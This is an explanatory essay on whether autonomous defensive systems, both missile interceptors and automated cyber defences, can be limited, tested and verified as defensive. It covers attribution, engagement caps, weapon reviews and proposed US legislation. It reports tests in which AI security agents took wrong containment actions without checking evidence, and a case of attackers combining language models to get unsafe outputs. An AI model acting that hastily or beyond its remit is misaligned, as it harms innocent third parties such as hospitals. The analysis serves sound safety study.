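In August 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, said the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could strike back without human involvement. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports his warning that it might hit an innocent party, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. His example was someone in China who makes an attack seem to come from Russia, so the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also feared that the country it hit would retaliate, according to The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014).

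Suppose an intruder hijacks a server in a foreign hospital and uses it to send a water company commands that would put too much chlorine in the water. The server also carries the hospital's laboratory results. The water company's program can detect that the commands are dangerous and that they come from the server's address, but not that the server belongs to a hospital or that an intruder controls it.

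Suppose an intruder attacks a company through a hijacked hospital server. If the company's defence program disables the server, doctors lose their test results. If the intruder controls 40 hijacked servers, the attack can continue from the other 39. Blocking the hospital's address stops the server's commands just as quickly and leaves the hospital running. Better still, the company could reject commands from every address that isn't on an approved list, which would also work against the other 39 servers.

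Disabling the server would also be hard to justify legally. The hijacking doesn't make the hospital's country responsible for the attack, so a countermeasure against that country would normally have no legal basis, though Schmitt notes a possible exception if the country failed in its own duty to stop the attack. The company's government might instead plead necessity, which excuses a breach of international law when nothing else would protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The government can make this plea without knowing who the attacker is, but the plea fails if blocking would work or if the response seriously harms another country's essential interests. Even if the hospital's own government had launched the attack, shutting down patient care would probably be disproportionate.

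Intruders often get into hospital systems. SWP's *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector* cites a database with 351 significant cyberattacks on healthcare worldwide between 2022 and 2025. That figure doesn't measure how often someone used healthcare organisations' machines to attack others, but an intruder who controls a server can use it that way.

### Why an attacker is harder to trace than a missile

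Radar can trace a rocket back to roughly where it was launched. A network address usually identifies only the last machine that passed on the traffic, and in some kinds of flood attack the attacker may forge even that address. To blame a state for the attack on the water company, investigators would have to find out which computer controlled the hospital's server, who was using that computer, and whether that person worked for a government. If they are 90 percent sure of each step given the one before, they are only 73 percent sure of the whole chain.

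Stroppa distinguishes technical attribution, which identifies the machine used in an attack, from legal attribution, which connects the act to a state. Software can help a lot with technical attribution. Legal attribution may depend on an informant or an intercepted phone call, which the program defending the network is unlikely to have. An intruder can also plant misleading evidence, for instance by reusing another group's code. Margulies adds that a program trained on past accusations may learn to attribute attacks to the countries accused most often. If most of its examples involve Iran, it may attribute a criminal gang's attack to Iran.

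An interceptor avoids most of this because it can destroy a rocket without knowing who launched it. A network defence can likewise block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it. The defender needs to identify the attacker mainly when it wants to act against whoever is responsible, which for a missile defence would mean firing at the launcher instead of the rocket.

### What defensive programs do now

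Organisations have long let software block traffic and quarantine suspicious files without asking anyone. Some products can take stronger action. For example, Microsoft's Defender can disconnect a computer or disable a user's account during certain attacks, and staff can reverse this afterwards. A product's settings largely determine what it may do without approval. Newer agents based on language models can also investigate an alert, choose a response and carry it out.

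Tests suggest that these agents act too readily. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models on 40 simulated security incidents each. GPT-5.2 acted to contain the attack in every incident, and in 82.5 percent of incidents at least one of those actions was wrong. It had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5 percent of its containment actions. The models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, so their main problem was a lack of restraint. Stronger models have come out since, and a simulation doesn't show how often a product with tighter permissions would make the same mistakes.

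How people grade an agent could make this worse. The scoring guide in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives top marks for speed to "immediate and decisive containment", and one of its examples of good timing is an agent that blocks a network connection before inspecting it further. *OpenSec*'s measure of evidence would count against an agent that did this. The guide has a separate score for collateral damage, which penalises an agent that deletes a whole folder of system programs to remove one infected file. The weight of that score will affect whether the agent learns restraint. Acting before checking is reasonable for a block that someone can lift in a minute, but not for deleting files.

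Companies rarely publish how often their products cut off the wrong machine, but even an error in a much simpler program can spread widely. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software made it mistake an essential Windows file for a virus. The software quarantined the file on computers around the world, and many of them kept restarting. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations. Every action the software took was meant to be defensive and stayed inside its owners' networks.

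### Which limits carry over

Most of the limits in an interceptor's operating envelope have an equivalent for network defence, but some need a different definition.

| Limit | For an interceptor | For a network defence program |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A zone on a map | Machines the owner has authority to change |
| Time | Permission to fire ends at noon | Each block expires unless someone renews it |
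| Number of engagements | Ten shots, then ask | Twenty machines cut off, then ask |
| Type of target | Objects with a missile's speed and path | Particular files, accounts and connections |
| No force before launch | Fire only at weapons in flight | Act only on hostile code or traffic that has reached the network |
| Human veto | Cancel the shot before it hits | Undo the block afterwards |

A geographical zone is much less useful on a computer network. The water company may keep its records on a rented server abroad, while the attacker uses a hijacked computer across the street. A geofence around the town would then stop the program from protecting the records but let it attack the neighbour's computer. A list of machines that the company owns or has permission to manage would be a much better boundary, and a runtime filter can enforce it without locating the machines.

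The rule that targets must be military by nature also works badly, because an army and a hospital may use identical servers, or even share one. This problem matters less if the program never acts outside its owner's network.

A cap on engagements works well for computer networks if it counts actions across the whole network. Each computer in the McAfee incident quarantined one file, so a limit of ten actions per computer would have changed nothing. A central counter that paused the program after 20 computers had quarantined a file could have kept most of the affected computers running. But a cap could also pause the defence during a real attack, because malicious software can spread to hundreds of machines in minutes, and an intruder might set off false alarms to use up the limit.

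Human supervision may work better for network defence than for missile defence, because staff can reverse a mistaken disconnection but not the shooting down of an airliner. The program can therefore act first and let a person review the decision a few minutes later. But if it disconnects a computer that monitors patients, someone may die before the review. A hospital can label such machines in advance and forbid the program to disconnect them without approval, which is much easier than recognising a hospital on somebody else's network. Intruders will then prefer the labelled machines, so the hospital needs staff who can respond to an alarm on one at any hour.

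## Can anyone check that a system is defensive, and that it will stay so?

A town that buys an interceptor with a geofence, a ten-shot cap and a ban on firing before an attacker launches still has to check that the machine obeys those limits. The neighboring country also wants to know, but has much less evidence. Even if both are satisfied, a later update or sabotage could change how the machine behaves. The owner is in the best position to check, because it can read the code, run trials and consult lawyers before anyone switches the system on.

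### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this duty begins when a state first studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. A state buying a weapon can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's review. Interceptors count as weapons because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". Buchan would review Iron Dome as a single weapon, including its radar and software, because the steps from spotting a rocket to firing at it form one continuous process.

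Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a robot vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which tests showed it works.

If technical experts can't show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to impose stricter conditions. One of Buchan's examples is restricting the system to exclusively defensive purposes. Even with such a review, a commander could follow that condition only if somebody had already defined defence in terms of target types, areas and times.

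More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. (The United States and Israel do so without being parties.) States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they are. Reviewers also assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. If a government expects to fire an interceptor only at missiles, its lawyers don't have to consider how a later government could use the same launcher.

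### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Reviewers rely heavily on test results. Suppose testers present an interceptor with 3,000 harmless aircraft, some real and some simulated, and it fires at none of them. If p is its chance of firing at a harmless aircraft and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all 3,000 without a mistake is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

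(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000.

If the true rate of mistakes were higher than one in 1,000, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The true rate could be zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

That guarantee is too weak for a gun on a busy coast. If 200 harmless aircraft pass each day, an error rate of one in 1,000 means the gun fires at one of them every five days on average. To show with the same confidence that it would make fewer than one such mistake in ten years, testers would need about 2.2 million trials without an error.

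The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the trials were really 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the interceptor always reacted to a given scenario in the same way. The testers would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to almost one in ten. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence or failures with a common cause. For example, thousands of simulations that use the same faulty radar model will all miss the same problem.

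Random trials are especially likely to miss accidents that happen only when several things go wrong together. The loss of the British Tornado to a Patriot battery, for example, depended on several unlucky conditions. If three such conditions were independent and each occurred on one flight in 50, all three would coincide on one flight in 125,000. The chance of seeing that combination even once in 3,000 random trials would be about 2 percent.

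Testers can deal with this by creating unlikely combinations on purpose. Savage's *UK develops test and evaluation capability for autonomous systems* describes Britain's Project Zeus, which combines live trials with a detailed synthetic copy of a test range. A synthetic range could easily repeat a rare combination with small variations. Deliberate tests are good at exposing faults, but they don't show how often the faults would occur in use, because the testers chose the cases.

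An enemy also chooses which situations the system faces. If an interceptor misjudges one flight path in a million, testers will probably never find that path, but an opponent who finds it can use it every time. A mathematical proof about the decision rules would cover every path, but only if the sensors measure the path correctly.

### When the system changes after the test

The results of the 3,000 trials apply only to the version of the software tested. If the system learns while it is in use, its software may be different a week later. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon able to change its own program in real time almost certainly can't be tested and verified well enough for anyone to permissibly field it. This is a serious problem for Gould and Hamilton's golem, which must be able to learn and adapt.

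American policy requires new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Lawyers disagree about when such a change calls for a new legal review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires another review only after a material change, such as giving a program that defends a state's own networks the ability to hack back. Making a drone lighter so that it uses less fuel would not require one. A learning system, however, may change materially without anyone deciding to change it.

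Software with a memory can behave differently over time even if its program never changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences too, without separating them from what it observed. These inferences affect its later behaviour, but the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. A missile interceptor is much simpler, but a town's system could have the same problem if it kept a record of which boats had seemed suspicious.

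One remedy that Richard and colleagues discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests. Engineers regularly give the frozen copy and the system in service the same sample of live inputs and compare their outputs. If the frozen copy treats a fishing boat as harmless and the system in service now treats it as a threat, somebody should investigate before the next patrol. The comparison shows that the system has changed, but a person still has to decide whether it has learned something useful or developed a fault.

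Ordinary updates cause a similar problem. At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials would take about three weeks of continuous work, and a system with weekly updates would be three versions ahead by then. *White paper* (2026), on bringing civilian research into defence, also concludes that recertifying from scratch after every patch can't keep pace with weekly updates. It points to a civilian tool that produces a timestamped record of the evidence after each patch, so that certifiers can see what changed and why. This record helps them decide which tests to repeat, but it doesn't make the old results apply to the new version.

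A designer can reduce retesting by keeping the most important limits in a small runtime filter that never learns, while the rest of the system can change. The filter needs fresh tests only when someone alters it or its inputs. But a filter that forbids shots at aircraft can behave differently without anyone altering it if the part that recognises aircraft is still learning.

Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, because opponents adapt and data shifts. Britain's military AI directive requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", so someone still has to decide what that rate is.

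### What a neighbour can verify

The owner's test results are unlikely to show a neighbouring country whether the system could attack it. The owner may refuse to share them, or share only the favourable ones. Even honest results only show how the system behaves with its current software and orders, while the neighbour is worried about what the owner might do in the future.

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this kind of worry in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that steps one country takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they look different, a country that only wants safety can buy weapons that don't threaten anyone, and a country that buys offensive ones gives its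 neighbours some warning. The dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

Jervis knew that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons often depends on the situation. He pointed out that Egypt relied on anti-aircraft weapons, which seem plainly defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. An interceptor can also free soldiers for an attack without ever firing across the border. Inspectors would learn something useful by confirming that a machine shot only at aircraft and missiles, but they still wouldn't know what its owner's army was planning.

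Software makes it harder to tell a defensive system from an offensive one. Turning a short-range missile into a long-range one requires a bigger motor and flight tests, which take months and which other countries may notice. Changing a target list can take minutes and isn't visible from outside. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI model's architecture and the computing power used to train it don't make it a weapon, but that its development, modification or deployment can. Examining the model therefore can't establish that its owner will use it only for defence.

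If the owner lets inspectors examine the software anyway, they could record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if the program does. A matching fingerprint on a later visit would show that they were examining the same program. It wouldn't show what the machine had been running between visits, and every legitimate update would produce a new fingerprint. If the program included a large neural network, the inspectors might also be unable to predict what it would do from the numbers inside it.

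Openness can also weaken the defence. An inspector who learns the minimum target speed at which a gun fires also learns how slowly a drone must fly to get past it. The owner could ask a neutral inspector to confirm that certain limits exist without revealing the figures, but then the neighbour would have to trust the inspector's competence and discretion.

Physical limits avoid some of these problems because they restrict the machine whatever program it runs.

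| Physical limit | What an inspector could examine | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | The size of the missile and its motor | Striking far inside another country | Striking near the border, or further in after moving the launcher |
| Fixed launcher | Its foundations and the lack of a vehicle | Advancing with an invading army | Covering troops and guns within range |
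| Non-explosive interceptor | The absence of a warhead | Damaging a wide area | Damaging whatever it hits directly |
| Few launch tubes | The number of tubes | A long bombardment | A short attack, or a longer one with reloading |

These limits work best together. An interceptor with a range of 5 kilometres can't reach a border 20 kilometres away, but a truck could carry it there within half an hour. If the launcher is also set in concrete, the owner would have to build another one near the border, which takes longer and is easier to spot. A non-explosive interceptor is still dangerous, because one weighing 10 kilograms and travelling at 1,000 metres a second carries 5 million joules. That is about as much energy as 1.2 kilograms of TNT, but the interceptor delivers nearly all of it to one spot.

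Reassuring the neighbour in this way makes the defence worse. An explosive warhead can destroy a missile by exploding nearby, whereas a non-explosive interceptor has to hit it. A short range also limits the time available. If a missile flies at 1,000 metres a second and must be stopped at least 3 kilometres away, an interceptor with a range of 5 kilometres has to hit it within two seconds, which leaves no time for a second shot. A country that fears a large attack may reasonably want longer range, which its neighbour may reasonably find threatening.

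A designer could give software some of the advantages of hardware by storing the target list on a chip that nobody can rewrite, under a seal that inspectors check. The owner could still break the seal or install a spare computer, but the neighbour would be more likely to notice that than a change made from a keyboard.

### Capture, false signals and human shields

The neighbour sees the machine's owner as the person most likely to alter it. The owner worries that anyone else might alter it, and needs different safeguards.

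A code that expires every few hours can stop a machine from working after an enemy captures it. The owner's crew enters a new code before the old one runs out, but the enemy doesn't have one. A related idea from Blycha and colleagues is to register AI agents and let people revoke their authority, but a revocation may never reach a captured machine whose radio is off, whereas an expiring code needs no message. However, a loyal crew cut off from headquarters can also run out of codes, and the code doesn't help if the enemy keeps the gun and replaces its computer.

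Digital signatures make it harder for outsiders to alter the software. The machine installs an update only if it carries a code that only someone with the owner's secret key could have produced. A thief or disloyal employee with the key can still get a harmful update accepted, so the owner might require signatures from two separate organisations. Even then, the signatures show only who approved the update, not whether it is safe. In 2010, for example, McAfee itself released an update that disabled computers.

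An enemy can deceive a system's sensors without tampering with its software. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a system identifies it as a military vehicle. The enemy may be trying to make the defender waste ammunition, or to provoke a shot that kills civilians and discredits the defender. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree makes deception harder, but it also makes the system miss more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of missiles, both will detect the same missile only about 90 percent of the time. An enemy who can't fool both sensors may still be able to jam one, which would stop the system from firing.

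Attackers may also place civilians where defensive fire would hurt them. The law of war forbids using people as shields, but the defender must still take care to spare them. A system that ignores civilians will kill some, but always holding fire near them gives attackers a reason to keep using them as shields. Allowing the system to shoot only at weapons in flight helps, because an attacker can't easily put a crowd beside a moving rocket. The system can also choose an interception point from which the wreckage should fall on empty ground. If the rocket's whole path lies over houses, there may be no such point, so someone must decide beforehand how much risk to the people below is acceptable.

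### What recent proposals would accept as evidence

Engineers in other dangerous industries often use an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that a gun will not fire at aircraft in a particular corridor, and the evidence might be 3,000 trials in which it never did. The engineers would then have to explain why conditions in those trials resemble the traffic, weather and deception the gun will face.

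Richard and colleagues think this argument is the weak part for AI agents in military command. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rely on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. Two of them are that repeated trials are independent and that results stay valid until someone declares a change. Testing the parts separately isn't enough either. In one experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs from a combination of two language models 43 percent of the time, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

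They still see value in testing. They think broad claims about such systems lack support, but that narrower ones are achievable as methods mature, for instance that an agent stays within a defined mission or that a checker blocks certain actions. Where evidence is missing, they would name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and set conditions under which approval expires. This favours the limits that are easiest to state, because an owner has a much better chance of supporting the claim "it stops after ten shots" than the claim "it acts only in defence".

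*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product whose changes people manage. When AI tools help to produce or summarise the evidence, the case should also record which evidence the tools generated and what would invalidate the argument. Otherwise the same error could affect both the weapon and the report used to approve it.

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) had earlier tried to turn ethical principles into things a buyer could test. Their *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* lists 565 questions about risk that the Pentagon could rewrite as contract requirements. They also wanted logs of where a system's data and software came from, and logs of its inputs and actions in use. Investigators could use the logs of inputs and actions to establish whether a gun had fired because of a bad track, rule or order.

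*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes two sets of records. A public international database would describe autonomous capabilities in general, such as facial recognition, with their uses and known risks. Each weapon's developer would keep a more detailed file on the weapon's components, tests, training needs and limits, and on how its capabilities affect one another. This division protects military secrets, but a neighbouring state could read about the dangers of automatic targeting in general and still not know what the launcher across the border can do.

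In June 2026, U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would make some evidence compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Approval would require a legal review, protection against tampering, plans for realistic tests that include enemy action, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings. Each approval would last three years, and changes to the system would require appropriate new tests.

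However, like the current directive, the bill exempts most operator-supervised missile interceptors. It also exempts cyber capabilities that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal. The argument for the first exemption is that armed forces have used interceptors for decades and need them quickly. But this exemption assumes that a defensive purpose and a supervisor make a weapon safe enough to need less evidence, and the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also operator-supervised interceptors.

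The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than disasters. The software fault that contributed to the Gettysburg's friendly fire also affected other ships, and a shared record might reveal such a pattern before anyone loses an aircraft.

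Liang thought the Senate draft faced an uncertain path through Congress, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's rules will also keep changing, because the order to update its directive on autonomous weapons requires annual reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.
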